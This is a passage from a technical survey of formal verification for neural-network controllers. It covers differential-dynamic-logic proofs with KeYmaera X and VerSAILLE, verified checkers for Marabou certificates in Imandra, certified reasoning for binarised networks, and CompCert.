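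In *Towards Formal Verification of Neural Networks in Cyber-Physical Systems*, which is separate from the collision work, Rossi, Bernardeschi and colleagues (2024) automatically translate fully connected feedforward networks into PVS and prove bounds on their output under safety-critical conditions. They apply the method to a controller for autonomous driving. Their networks use non-linear activation functions, and PVS has an advantage here because NASA's packages can bound real-valued expressions. Proving bounds on a translated network does not prove the translator correct, and they present the translator as automatic rather than verified.

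John Siratt at NASA is working on convolutional networks. According to NASA's staff page *John V Siratt*, he leads the development of verification tools for a project on drones that respond to emergencies. The tools include a formal model of convolution, written in PVS and the programming language Typed Racket. He also wrote NASALib's general theory of matrices and vectors, whose entries can be real, fixed-point or floating-point numbers. The same library could therefore support theorems about both the exact network and the rounded arithmetic on the drone.

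## Proving a neural controller safe in differential dynamic logic

A bound on a network's output isn't enough to prove a car or an aircraft safe, because each output changes the next input. To handle this feedback, Vehicle's users write an induction for each system, and they have to find the right property of the network themselves. Differential dynamic logic, or dL, supplies general rules for such inductions. VerSAILLE, a method from 2024, starts from a dL proof that a family of controllers is safe and derives the property that a particular network must have.

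### Programs that contain differential equations

Platzer (2025) describes dL as a logic for specifying and verifying hybrid systems, which combine discrete steps, such as a controller's decisions, with continuous motion. Its programs have seven forms:

| Program | Effect |
|---|---|
| x := e | sets x to the value of e |
| x := * | sets x to any real number |
| ?Q | continues only if Q is true |
| x′ = f(x) & Q | lets x follow the differential equation for any length of time, as long as Q stays true |
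| α ; β | runs α, then β |
| α ∪ β | runs either α or β |
| α* | runs α any number of times |

The formula [α]Q means that Q holds after every possible run of α. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, illustrate this with a car whose position p must stay positive and whose controller sets the velocity v directly, at least once every T seconds:

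```
ctrl   =  v := * ; ?(p + T*v > 0)
plant  =  t := 0 ; (p' = v, t' = 1 & t <= T)

T > 0 and p > 0  ->  [(ctrl ; plant)*] p > 0
```

The proof uses the invariant p > 0. During one pass of the loop, the car moves in a straight line from p towards p + Tv. Both p and p + Tv are positive, so every point between them is too. Since the loop may repeat any number of times, the theorem holds for unlimited time.

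Here `ctrl` is a control envelope, which describes all the allowed decisions, and a proof about it covers every controller that stays within them. According to *Embedding Differential Dynamic Logic in PVS* (Slagel, Muñoz and colleagues, 2024), KeYmaera X, the prover for dL, checks such proofs with a small trusted core that assumes the axioms of the logic.

### From an envelope to a property of the network

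An older technique, ModelPlex, uses dL's proof rules to turn an envelope into a monitor, a formula that compares the values before and after a decision. If the monitor is true, the envelope allows the decision. For the simple car, the monitor requires that p + Tv⁺ > 0, where v⁺ is the new velocity, and that the controller leave p unchanged and reset the clock.

Engineers originally evaluated monitors while the system was running. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) use them before deployment. VerSAILLE gives a network verifier the query "invariant and not monitor", which for the car is

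p > 0 and p + Tv⁺ ≤ 0.

Suppose T is 1 and the network computes v⁺ = −ReLU(p − 1). Then p + v⁺ equals p when p ≤ 1 and equals 1 when p > 1, so the answer is "unsat". A network that always outputs −1/2 fails at p = 0.3, where the car would end up at −0.2.

The theorem that links the two proofs assumes a dL proof that the envelope keeps the system safe, with a given invariant and a correct monitor:

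If a sound verifier returns "unsat" for "invariant and not monitor" on the network g, then

init → [(mirror(g) ; plant)*] safe

is valid. The program mirror(g) behaves exactly like the network. It sets the outputs to arbitrary numbers and then continues only if they satisfy a formula for the network's input–output relation. For a ReLU network, Bollig's formula would do. The theorem also covers sigmoid, tanh and most other common activation functions.

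The proof is by induction on the number of passes through the loop. At the start of a pass, the state satisfies the invariant, and the verifier has shown that the network's decision then satisfies the monitor. The envelope therefore allows that decision, and whatever the plant does next is also a possible run of the envelope's system. The dL proof covers that run, so the new state is safe and satisfies the invariant.

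Only part of this chain is machine-checked:

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| The envelope is safe | proof in KeYmaera X |
| The monitor fits the envelope | ModelPlex derivation by dL's rules |
| The two results combine | proof on paper |
| The network satisfies the property | answer from unproved software |

KeYmaera X in turn relies on Mathematica to eliminate quantifiers over the real numbers (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, 2025). This adds Mathematica to the trusted base, which is a real concern because it gave a wrong answer in the active corner comparison.

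Networks are reliable only on the range of inputs they were trained on, so VerSAILLE lets the user add a test to the plant that discards any run in which the variables leave that range. With this test, "safe for unlimited time" means safe for as long as the system stays inside the range.

### Polynomial properties and linear verifiers

The simple car gives a linear query, but braking distances grow with the square of the speed, so realistic queries contain polynomials. They also combine constraints with "and" and "or" in any arrangement, while most network verifiers require linear constraints in a fixed layout. Teuber and colleagues built an algorithm called Mosaic that lets such verifiers handle these queries, and implemented it for ReLU networks in a tool called N³V.

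Mosaic first adds linear approximations to the query. Take the condition p ≥ v²/200 for speeds v from 0 to 100. It follows from the cruder condition

(v ≤ 50 and p ≥ 12.5) or (v > 50 and p ≥ 50).

Mosaic adds the statement that the crude condition implies the exact one. This statement is always true on the given range, so adding it does not change the query's meaning. Other linear conditions approximate the polynomial from the opposite side.

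The algorithm then divides the input space into non-overlapping regions and produces one linear query for each, listing all the forbidden outputs for that region. A naive expansion would produce a separate query for every combination of conditions, making the verifier analyse the same inputs repeatedly. For one of the collision-avoidance networks, up to 39 trillion combinations are logically possible, but Mosaic produced 19,000 queries.

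The linear verifier nnenum then checks the queries. Some of its counterexamples may be false alarms because the approximations are loose. A ReLU network is affine on a polyhedron around each counterexample, and nnenum can return both the polyhedron and the affine map. Aleksandrov and Völlinger list such pieces in Coq, but Mosaic uses them only where the linear check failed. Mosaic substitutes the affine map into the original polynomials and uses the solver Z3 to check whether the polyhedron contains an actual violation. The only variables in the Z3 problem are the network's inputs, however many neurons the network has.

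Teuber and colleagues prove on paper that Mosaic is sound and complete, which means it reports "unsafe" exactly when a real counterexample exists in the given range. Mosaic can also list every unsafe region instead of stopping at the first.

### Cruise control

In the cruise-control study a car follows another that drives at constant speed. Let p be the gap, v its rate of change (negative when the gap is closing) and a the acceleration that the controller chooses, with positive values for braking. With maximum braking B, the invariant is

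p > 0 and 2Bp ≥ v²,

which means that full braking can still prevent a crash. The main condition on a decision is that this remains true after T seconds:

2B(p + Tv + ½T²a) > (v + Ta)².

A further condition excludes a crash partway through the step.

Teuber and colleagues set B to 100 and T to 0.1. If the gap is 5 and v is −25, full braking needs a gap of 25²/200 = 3.125, so the car is still safe. If it coasts for one step, the gap shrinks to 2.5 and the crash is unavoidable. The controller has to brake with at least about 21.6. (In metres and seconds, the maximum of 100 would be some ten times what a road car can manage, so the numbers suit a benchmark better than a vehicle.)

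The paper's printed formulas mix two sign conventions for a. Taken literally, they would let the car accelerate towards the one in front. KeYmaera X could not have proved that version safe, so the error is presumably only in the text.

The larger of two trained networks had four layers of 64 neurons. N³V took 87 seconds to find it unsafe, with unsafe decisions on about 3% of the inputs. In one simulation, a decision near the state in the example led to a crash. Teuber and colleagues retrained the network, starting about 13% of the training runs inside the unsafe regions. After two rounds, it made unsafe decisions only at gaps below 0.08, and N³V certified it as safe everywhere else in 124 seconds. An emergency brake can cover those small gaps, but the unlimited guarantee then strictly applies to the network and the brake together.

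General solvers did much worse on the same network. Z3 and a variant of it gave no answer, three others ran for more than 12 hours, and Mathematica ran out of memory. Another alternative is to use tools that compute the reachable states of the whole loop. In *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning*, Mitsch objects to their time limits and to the amount of code in them that has to be correct. Only one of four such tools proved anything here, and it needed 711 seconds to show safety for a tenth of a second on 0.009% of the states.

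### Collision avoidance

The aircraft study uses the VerticalCAS networks that Julian and colleagues checked in 2019, and it reuses the envelope and invariant from Jeannin's KeYmaera X proof. Teuber and colleagues considered intruders in level flight, with 6 to 40 seconds left before a possible collision. There is one network for each previous advisory:

| Previous advisory | Result | Hours | Unsafe regions |
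|---|---|---|---|
| do not climb | safe | 0.35 | none |
| do not descend | safe | 0.28 | none |
| descend at 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5.45 | 49,428 |
| climb at 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5.18 | 34,658 |
| strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.05 | 5,360 |
| strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.89 | 11,323 |
| strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 3.66 | 5,259 |
| strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.45 | 7,846 |

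In one unsafe case, the system had issued an advisory to climb. The network then switched it to a descent, which led to a near mid-air collision six seconds later. The number of regions is a poor measure of danger because it depends on how finely the network divides its input space.

For "do not climb", the linear approximations alone produced false alarms, and only the exact check with Z3 established safety. The 2019 method relied on linear approximations, so it could not have proved this result.

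The two "safe" results have limited scope. The analysis leaves out "clear of conflict" advisories, the source of most counterexamples in 2019, and both networks have counterexamples when the intruder may climb or descend. An aircraft also switches between networks. Once the "do not climb" network issues a climb advisory, a different network takes over, and most of the others are unsafe. The combined system therefore has no guarantee of unlimited safety.

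Even so, an exhaustive search can find faults that testing misses. Teuber and colleagues also trained a controller to steer an airship around obstacles in gusty wind. It flew 30,000 steps without a crash, but N³V found potentially unsafe decisions in large parts of the controller's input space. The dangerous sequences of gusts were possible but hardly ever occurred in random wind.

### Allowing for rounding errors

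All these results assume the network computes in exact arithmetic. The 2025 extension by Teuber and colleagues accounts for bounded errors in sensing, computation and steering. It begins with a problem in the envelopes.

A robot at distance p from a wall can only drive towards it. Its envelope allows any speed v ≥ 0 with Tv ≤ p, which is safe in exact arithmetic. At the wall the only permitted speed is 0, so even the smallest upward rounding error causes a collision. Stopping earlier doesn't help, because the errors add up and the robot can never back away. Once errors are allowed, no controller can be proved safe with this envelope, however precise its arithmetic. This problem doesn't arise if the robot can also reverse.

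Teuber and colleagues define robustness as a game. One player, Demon, chooses the control action, and the other, Angel, chooses the errors and the behaviour of the environment. (In game logic Demon is the player who tries to keep the system safe, hence the paper's title.) An envelope is robust if Demon always has a permitted action that stays safe whatever Angel does. For a particular network, the condition is that its own action must survive every error. With an output error of at most δ, the robot's network has to satisfy

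if p ≥ 0 and |ε| ≤ δ, then p − T(v⁺ + ε) ≥ 0.

A verifier can treat ε as one more input.

The worked example uses the formula v⁺ = 9.5 − 100/(p + 10) in place of a network, with T = 1 and errors of up to 0.25 in both the sensor and the output. When the robot is at the wall, the sensor can read a distance of up to 0.25, for which the formula gives a velocity of about −0.256. Adding the worst output error gives about −0.006, so the robot still moves backwards. If the 9.5 were 10, the robot would stand still at the wall without errors, and an error could push it into the wall.

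A tool called Daisy then uses the known error bound to choose how many bits each variable gets, and generates fixed-point code. For the robot, 17 bits were enough instead of 32, and the running time fell from 68 clock cycles to 30.

The cruise-control envelope from 2024 was not robust. Near the edge of the invariant, the car must brake at exactly the maximum, and braking slightly less leads to a crash. Teuber and colleagues revised the envelope, proved the new one safe and robust in KeYmaera X, and verified the network with errors of up to 1.0 in its acceleration. The verification took 9.3 minutes, compared with 2 minutes for exact arithmetic. Code generation took another hour and a half, but saved less than 4% of the bits and did not make the code run faster.

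The two safe collision-avoidance networks also passed, in 27 and 19 minutes. They choose among advisories, so a tiny error can change the choice when two advisories are nearly tied. The proof shows that wherever this can happen, the resulting advisory is still safe.

This is stronger than an "unsat" for exact numbers because it covers the code that will run. But it adds Daisy's error analysis and the hardware compiler to the trusted base. The robustness condition is sufficient but not necessary, so an envelope that fails it may still be robust.

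### A highway that was too polite

The highway study tested the approach in a training environment supplied by somebody else. It was an entry for a public case-study challenge, which provided a written specification and a simulator, highway-env. Prebet and colleagues proved in KeYmaera X that their envelope prevents collisions on a single lane, even when reaction times and braking power vary. For a car behind another, the starting condition is that if both braked, the rear car would stop at least a car's length behind the front car, even with the rear car's brakes at their weakest and the front car's at their strongest.

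A network with two layers of 256 neurons then drove 1,000 simulated trips without a crash. N³V checked it against the envelope in 3.6 hours and found 14,917 unsafe regions. Prebet and colleagues simulated trips that started in those regions and produced 538 crashes.

The cause was how highway-env controls the other cars. It uses a model designed for studying congestion, in which cars rarely brake, whereas the specification allows a car in front to brake as hard as it can. The network had therefore never needed to keep its distance. When Prebet and colleagues made the other cars brake more often, the network crashed in 99.6% of trips.

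They found two more mismatches. In the specification, the action FASTER increases the speed. In the simulator, it raises a target speed, and the car brakes if the target is still below its current speed. They had corrected this mismatch before training the network.

The other mismatch appeared when they trained a smaller network with harder-braking traffic. This network also had no crashes in 1,000 trips, but N³V found 11,059 unsafe regions. Thousands of simulated trips starting in those regions ended in crashes. When they reran these cases with the car braking instead, which the proof guarantees to be safe, 181 still crashed with the original traffic and 40 with the harder-braking traffic.

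The simulator advances in small time steps, whereas the proof covers continuous motion. In the simplest stepping method, a braking car keeps its old speed for a whole step before slowing down. Braking from 25 metres per second at 5 metres per second squared takes 62.5 metres, but with steps of a tenth of a second the simulated car takes 63.75 metres. Whether two cars touch can therefore depend on the step size. In such cases the simulated result is physically wrong, but the network still learns from it.

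The same monitor formula also works at run time, without verifying the network. A monitor replaces an unsafe action with one from a backup controller, while a shield makes the network take its most probable safe action. With a monitor or a shield, the first network had no crashes in either kind of traffic. In the original traffic, the monitor lowered the driving score from 17.6 to 16.7, and the shield did not lower it. For a car with an obvious fallback, run-time checking looks like the better choice today, since it removes the network verifier from the trusted base. Verification in advance makes more sense where no fallback exists, or for finding faults in a training set-up.

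### The same logic inside PVS

Earlier work in Coq and Isabelle proved most of dL sound, with the aim of building a verified kernel for KeYmaera X. Plaidypvs, by Slagel and colleagues at NASA, is instead meant for everyday use of the logic inside PVS. It defines the meaning of each hybrid program as a relation between the states before and after it runs, and proves each dL rule it offers as a PVS lemma. Proving the rules for differential equations required adding mathematics to PVS, including the theorem that guarantees unique solutions.

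One of its examples is an aircraft that turns and then flies straight. During the turn, the aircraft's position (x, y) follows x′ = −y, y′ = x. One rule lets us prove that the aircraft stays on a circle without solving these equations, by checking that the derivative of x² + y² is zero. That derivative is 2x(−y) + 2yx = 0.

With Plaidypvs, a user could replace the paper proof of the theorem behind VerSAILLE with a machine-checked one. The theorem covers all envelopes, plants and networks, and a user could state it in Plaidypvs because PVS can quantify over hybrid programs. The same file could then contain both the PVS network models of Rossi and colleagues and the model of the physics. Users would also have NASA's libraries of trigonometric functions. Slagel and colleagues plan to add the active corner method to speed up quantifier elimination.

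The gain in trust would be smaller than it first appears. PVS checks the rules of dL, but it is a larger body of code to trust than KeYmaera X's core, and the network verifier's "unsat" would still be an assumption. Slagel and colleagues report no neural controller among their examples, and they name urban air mobility and wildland firefighting as the next applications.

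## Checking a verifier's proof after each run

Vehicle's car theorem and the controllers that Teuber and colleagues verified both depend on an "unsat" from a network verifier, and nobody has proved the verifier's code correct. Doing so would be hard, because these programs are large and their developers keep tuning them for speed. Instead, the verifier can output a proof with each "unsat" for a much smaller program to check. Then only the smaller program needs to be proved correct, and this has to be done only once.

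The idea goes back to proof-carrying code, George Necula's term from the 1990s for programs that come with a proof of their own safety, so that the recipient can check the proof instead of trusting the sender. Komendantskaya (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, extends the term to systems that combine ordinary code with neural networks. She argues that certificates help only if the checker is much simpler than the verifier and is itself strongly guaranteed to be correct. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, added certificates and a simple checker to the verifier Marabou, but that checker was written in C++ and not proved correct. A checker with a proof of correctness followed in 2025.

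### A tree of cases with a sum at each leaf

A Marabou query consists of linear equations, a lower and an upper bound for every variable, and a list of ReLU constraints. In the form the proved checker uses, each hidden neuron has an input b, an output f and an extra variable a = f − b, which is never negative. The neuron is either off, with f = 0 and b ≤ 0, or on, with a = 0 and b ≥ 0. Splitting on a neuron therefore changes only the bounds.

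Marabou first looks for a solution to the equations and bounds, ignoring the ReLU constraints. If there is none, the answer is "unsat". If there is one but it violates a ReLU constraint, Marabou picks a neuron, splits the query into an "off" case and an "on" case, and repeats the process on each. The certificate records this search as a tree. Each internal node represents a split, and each leaf holds a list of numbers that shows a contradiction.

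For the toy network N(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), the query looks for an output y of at least 3/2. With h1 and h2 as the outputs of the two neurons, one possible tree is:

```
split on neuron 1
  off (h1 = 0):   y = -h2,  h2 >= 0,  y >= 3/2        contradiction
  on  (h1 = x):   split on neuron 2
      off (h2 = 0, x <= 1):   y = x,  x <= 1,  y >= 3/2    contradiction
      on  (h2 = x - 1):       y = 1,  y >= 3/2             contradiction
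```

The tree has three leaves, although there are four activation patterns. When the first neuron is off, the output can't be positive whatever the second neuron does, so Marabou doesn't need to split again. On larger networks, stopping early can keep the number of leaves far below 2^k.

To see the contradiction at the middle leaf, write each constraint with the variables on the left and add them up:

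```
  y - x  <=   0
      x  <=   1
     -y  <=  -3/2
  ------------------
      0  <=  -1/2
```

The variables cancel, and what remains is false, so no x and y can satisfy all three constraints.

Adding the constraints is enough here, but usually they have to be multiplied by suitable numbers first so that the variables cancel. An equation can be multiplied by any number, but an inequality only by a non-negative one, because a negative number would reverse it. By the Farkas lemma, a finite set of linear constraints has no real solution exactly when some combination of this kind gives 0 ≤ c for a negative number c.

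The list of multipliers is therefore a complete proof. *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) writes each equation as two inequalities and reduces checking the proof to three tests: no multiplier is negative, the variables cancel, and the right-hand sides add up to a negative number. It also gives a pen-and-paper proof that a contradiction among constraints in d variables never needs more than d + 1 of them. The middle leaf has two variables and uses three constraints, each with multiplier 1.

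Marabou stores multipliers only for the equations. The checker uses them to combine the equations into one, then sets each variable to whichever bound makes the left side largest. At the middle leaf, the combined equation is x − y = 0. Since x is at most 1 and y is at least 3/2, the left side is at most −1/2 and cannot be 0.

Marabou produces the multipliers as it searches. A run can tighten bounds many thousands of times, and storing a separate proof for each new bound would waste memory. Isac and colleagues therefore have Marabou keep two lists of multipliers per variable, one that justifies its current upper bound and one for its lower bound. Marabou updates them whenever a bound improves. If a variable's lower bound exceeds its upper bound, subtracting one list from the other gives the certificate for that leaf. In their experiments, this slowed Marabou by 5.7% on average.

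The tree itself can still become enormous. The verification problem is NP-complete, so if every "unsat" result had a short certificate, NP would equal coNP, which few complexity theorists expect.

### The soundness theorem in Imandra

In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues rewrote the checker in Imandra, a proof assistant whose users write programs in a subset of OCaml and prove theorems about those same programs. Their theorem is therefore about the program that runs, unlike the Agda proof about Vehicle's compiler.

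The checker's main function, `check_tree`, is short and recursive. At a leaf, it tests the multipliers. At a split, it updates the bounds for the two cases and calls itself on both subtrees. It also confirms that the query contains the ReLU constraint being split, because a certificate that split on a constraint that isn't in the query could skip inputs that violate the property. Marabou may also split a variable's range at a number k, into x ≤ k and x ≥ k. The certificate stores k only once, so even a faulty certificate can't leave a gap between the two cases.

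The soundness theorem is:

If `check_tree` accepts a tree for the query (A, u, l, C), then no vector x satisfies Ax = 0, l ≤ x ≤ u and every ReLU constraint in C.

The matrix A holds the equations, u and l are the upper and lower bounds, and C is the list of ReLU constraints. The theorem also assumes that the parts of the query have matching dimensions, which the checker tests separately.

The proof is by induction, following the recursion of `check_tree`. At a leaf, suppose some x satisfies the constraints, and write each inequality in the form "expression ≥ 0". At x, every equation contributes 0 to the combination and every inequality contributes 0 or more, so the total is not negative. But the checker has computed that the total is negative for every x, so no such x exists.

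This argument uses only the easy half of the Farkas lemma, so Desmartin and colleagues proved only that half in Imandra. The harder half guarantees that every contradiction has a certificate, which isn't needed to check whether a given certificate is valid.

At a split, the proof must show that any solution of the parent query also solves one of the two child queries. For a ReLU split, a solution with b < 0 has f = 0 and falls into the "off" case, while a solution with b ≥ 0 has a = 0 and falls into the "on" case. By the induction hypothesis, neither child has a solution, so the parent has none either.

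Imandra has no matrix libraries comparable to those used in earlier Coq proofs of the Farkas lemma, so for the machine-checked proof Desmartin and colleagues converted Marabou's matrices into lists of polynomials and proved that the conversion loses no solutions. Bounds were awkward to handle because some functions look up a bound by its position and others work through the whole list recursively. Imandra automated much of the routine work, including finding the induction scheme. The proof of the Farkas lemma, with its auxiliary lemmas, is nearly 200 lines long. An earlier version, *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024), proved the leaf step but only some of the facts about splits.

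An error in the published paper shows the value of the machine check. As printed, its lemma about ReLU splits gives the neuron's input an upper bound of 0 in the "on" case. This would exclude every positive input and make the lemma false. The paper's code correctly sets the lower bound to 0. Imandra could not have proved the printed version, so the error is presumably only a typo.

The trusted base now consists of Imandra, the software that compiles and runs the checker, and the code that reads the query and the certificate from Marabou's output. It no longer includes Marabou's search heuristics or linear solver.

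### Exact fractions and their cost

The C++ checker computes in floating point, so it can make the same kind of mistake as the verifier it checks. Suppose the total at some leaf is

10^16 + 1 − 10^16 − 1/2.

The exact value is 1/2, which is positive, so the certificate proves nothing. But in the usual 64-bit format, 10^16 + 1 rounds to 10^16, so a program that adds from left to right gets −1/2 and accepts the certificate. Imandra avoids this error by computing with exact fractions. Exact arithmetic also makes the theorem apply to the running program, because the Farkas argument holds for real numbers but not for rounded ones.

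Arithmetic with exact fractions takes more work than arithmetic with floating-point numbers. When a computer stores a weight of 0.1 in 64 bits, the stored value is exactly 3602879701896397/36028797018963968, and multiplying or adding such fractions can make them longer. Floating-point numbers stay the same size, and a processor can add two in a single instruction.

Desmartin and colleagues tested the checker on two sets of small networks. Networks in the first set predict whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide, and those in the second steer a robot. Marabou produced certificates for 293 "unsat" answers on the first set and 213 on the second, and the team evaluated the certificates smaller than 5 MB. Both checkers accepted all of these.

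| Benchmark | ReLU neurons | Certificates | Marabou, average | C++ checker, average | Imandra checker, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vehicle collisions | 137 | 276 | 5.40 s | 0.003 s | 24.64 s |
| robot navigation | 32 | 180 | 5.62 s | 0.03 s | 26.72 s |

Checking the proofs in Imandra took nearly five times as long as finding the answers. It was roughly 8,000 times slower than the C++ checker on the first benchmark and 900 times slower on the second.

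Besides exact arithmetic, the Imandra checker's use of lists to store vectors probably slows it down. Lists suit proofs by induction, but reaching the hundredth entry means stepping through the 99 before it. Most entries in these vectors are also zero. Desmartin and colleagues suspect that the lists and the arithmetic together explain most of the slowdown, but they have not measured the two separately. They expect better data structures to help considerably. For a small controller that needs checking once before release, 25 seconds is already acceptable.

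### Bound-tightening lemmas and large certificates

The benchmarks used a restricted version of Marabou. Normally Marabou also deduces new bounds from the ReLU constraints, which saves many splits. On inputs between 0 and 2, for example, the toy network's first neuron is always on, so Marabou doesn't need to split on it. Deducing such a bound depends on the definition of ReLU, so no combination of linear constraints can justify it. The certificate instead records the new bound as a lemma, together with the rule used to derive it.

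The C++ checker supports these lemmas. Desmartin and colleagues wrote Imandra code for them too, but the soundness theorem doesn't cover that code, and they switched the lemmas off in Marabou for the benchmarks. They describe the lemmas as key to verifying larger networks, so this is the most important gap in the checker itself.

In 2022 Isac and colleagues ran the C++ checker on the larger ACAS Xu networks, for which Marabou returned 113 "unsat" answers with more than 1.46 million leaves in total. The checker rejected 77 leaves, spread over 16 of the answers. The researchers passed each of these leaves to cvc5, a general-purpose solver with more reliable arithmetic, which confirmed in under 20 seconds that it had no solution. Marabou's answers were therefore right, but some of its proofs were wrong, probably because of rounding. The experiment also suggests using a fast verifier for most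 of the search and a slower, more precise solver for the few leaves whose proofs fail.

Certificate size is a harder problem. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of about 302,000 lists of multipliers per "unsat" query on ACAS Xu, counting both leaves and lemmas. Each list has one entry per equation, and a network with 300 neurons has about 600 equations. Marabou ran out of its 16 GB of memory on 57 of 180 queries while recording its proofs.

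Much of this material is unnecessary, because Marabou stores lemmas as it finds them, before it's clear whether any contradiction will use them. The 2025 method traces which lemmas each leaf depends on and deletes the rest. It then looks for leaves whose total is more negative than it needs to be. In the paper's worked example, the total is −2, and one lemma contributes −1. Without that lemma the total is −1, which is still negative, so the lemma can be deleted too.

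On ACAS Xu, the two steps together made certificates 82% smaller and cut the C++ checker's average time from 66 seconds to 8. Deleting the unused lemmas alone prevented every memory failure and raised the number of "unsat" answers from 82 to 107, although 29 queries then timed out. Smaller certificates would help the Imandra checker too, but its theorem doesn't yet cover many of the remaining lemmas.

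This all applies only to verifiers that work like Marabou. Tools such as α,β-CROWN propagate bounds instead, and *TorchLean* (2026) includes a Lean checker for bound-propagation certificates.

### From the network file to the constraints

The Imandra theorem begins with the matrix, the bounds and the list of ReLU constraints. Marabou builds all three from the network file and the property, and the theorem doesn't refer to the file itself. Suppose Marabou's file reader lost the bias −1 in the toy network. Marabou would then analyse ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), which is always 0, and could produce a valid certificate that the output stays below 1/2. Imandra would accept the certificate, although the real network outputs 1 at x = 1.

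Marabou also simplifies each query before it starts recording a proof, and the certificates don't cover this preprocessing. In some of the benchmark runs, preprocessing alone solved the query, so there was no certificate to check.

Desmartin and colleagues plan to extend the theorem back to the original verification problem, and from there to Vehicle specifications through a verified compiler. The Coq converter by Gummersbach and colleagues does part of this for ONNX files, but it outputs a Coq definition, which Imandra can't read. For now, a user who wants to cover every step would have to combine results from Coq and Imandra by hand.

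A certificate can also cover a translation. Some verifiers first replace a network with a smaller, cruder one that is easier to analyse, and a bug in this step would invalidate the result. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a two-part certificate. One part proves the property for the small network, and the other proves that the small network over-approximates the original. The translation program then needs no correctness proof, but every new network needs its own certificate. The proposal is work in progress and uses Marabou for the proofs and CORA for the simplification.

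### Networks made of bits

In a binarised network, every weight is 1 or −1 and every neuron outputs a single bit. There is no floating-point arithmetic, so the usual difference between exact and rounded networks does not arise. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, built a solver for these networks, along with a checker that has been proved correct.

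A neuron outputs 1 exactly when its weighted sum plus its bias is at least 0. Take a neuron with inputs x1, x2 and x3, weights 1, −1 and 1, and bias −1. The condition is

x1 − x2 + x3 − 1 ≥ 0.

A bit and its negation add up to 1, so −x2 equals (not x2) − 1, and the condition becomes

x1 + (not x2) + x3 ≥ 2.

The neuron's output, x4, is true exactly when at least two of "x1", "not x2" and "x3" are true. Every neuron becomes a counting rule like this one. Robustness is just as easy to express. The solver looks for an input that differs from a given one in at most a fixed number of bits and produces a different output.

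This makes it possible to use SAT solvers, programs that decide whether a logical formula can be true. SAT solvers have produced checkable proofs for years, but most accept only clauses, which are statements joined by "or". Rewriting the counting rules as clauses requires many extra variables, and a network with a few hundred neurons can become a formula with millions of clauses. Yang and colleagues instead extended the solver CryptoMiniSat to work with the counting rules directly, and extended the proof format and checker to match.

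Suppose, for example, that the solver has already established that x4 is false, and its next proof step uses the rule above to derive the clause "not x1 or not x3". The checker assumes the opposite, that x1 and x3 are both true. Two of the three statements are then true, so x4 must be true. This contradicts x4 being false, so the checker accepts the clause. A full proof is a long list of such steps that ends with a contradiction in the formula itself.

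The solver and a helper program that adds details to speed up checking have no correctness proofs. An error in either can lead to a rejected proof but not to a false certificate. The checker is proved correct down to its machine code through CakeML, a compiler with its own correctness proof. This guarantee is stronger than the Imandra checker's because the trusted base no longer includes the compiler.

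Before the project was finished, Yang and colleagues found a bug in the solver by running benchmarks through the checker. When the solver rewrote a counting rule whose output was false, it negated the rule's inputs but kept watching for the old, unnegated ones, and then drew wrong conclusions. The researchers say ordinary testing would have had trouble finding this bug.

### Counting counterexamples

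A yes-or-no answer about robustness is often uninformative because most networks have some counterexample, as in 835 of the benchmark's 960 problems. The number of counterexamples is more useful, and a program can estimate it for binarised networks.

The method, called approximate model counting, adds random constraints, each of which fixes whether an even or an odd number of certain bits are true. Each constraint removes about half of the solutions. Once few enough remain, the program counts them and scales the result up. If 50 solutions remain after 10 constraints, the estimate is 50 × 2^10 = 51,200. With the settings that Yang and colleagues used, the estimate has at least an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.8 of the true number.

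An Isabelle proof establishes this guarantee for any kind of logical constraint, and Yang and colleagues adapted it to binarised networks. The certificate records how many random constraints were added and which solutions remained. The certificate checker tests each of these solutions, then has the solver produce an "unsat" proof that there are no others. The machine-code checker checks that proof. The checkers can't confirm that the random choices were really random, so that remains an assumption.

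The time limit was 500 seconds for yes-or-no queries and 5,000 seconds for counting:

| Task | Method | Answered | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 "unsat" queries | clauses (CaDiCaL) | 77 | 77 |
| 125 "unsat" queries | linear inequalities over bits (RoundingSat) | 123 | 67 |
| 125 "unsat" queries | counting rules (Yang and colleagues) | 125 | 124 |
| 960 counting queries | clauses (ApproxMCCert) | 663 | 41 |
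| 960 counting queries | counting rules (Yang and colleagues) | 832 | 827 |

The new method certified 99% of the yes-or-no queries and 86% of the counting queries, compared with 62% and 4% for the best earlier methods. RoundingSat solved nearly every yes-or-no query, but its checker could confirm only about half of the proofs in time. The clause-based counter had a similar problem because its certificates had to list the value of every extra variable in every solution. Both methods were limited by their certificates, which suggests that the solver and proof format need to be designed together.

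As with Marabou, the translation from the network file to the constraints has not been proved correct. The checker starts from a text file with one line for each counting rule. If the program that writes this file changed a threshold of 2 to 3, every later proof would be about a different network. But this translation looks much easier to prove correct than Marabou's. Each neuron corresponds to one line, and the translation replaces −x with (not x) − 1 and adjusts a whole number. A short proof in a proof assistant could cover that, whereas the older clause-based encoding would need a longer proof about all its extra variables.

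## What a verified translation adds to a verification workflow

Proved translators for neural networks are too new to have a track record. The best evidence about their value comes from compilers, which translate ordinary programs into machine instructions. One C compiler has a machine-checked proof, and researchers have tested it alongside unproved ones.

### Evidence from a verified C compiler

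CompCert translates a large subset of C into assembly code. Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* describes an early version with 14 passes and eight intermediate languages. Most of it is written in Coq, with a Coq proof that each pass preserves the program's meaning. According to CompCert's *Context and motivations*, the resulting theorem is that if the compiler turns a source program S into code C without reporting an error, the observable behaviour of C is one of the possible observable behaviours of S. "Observable behaviour" covers the program's input and output and whether it terminates.

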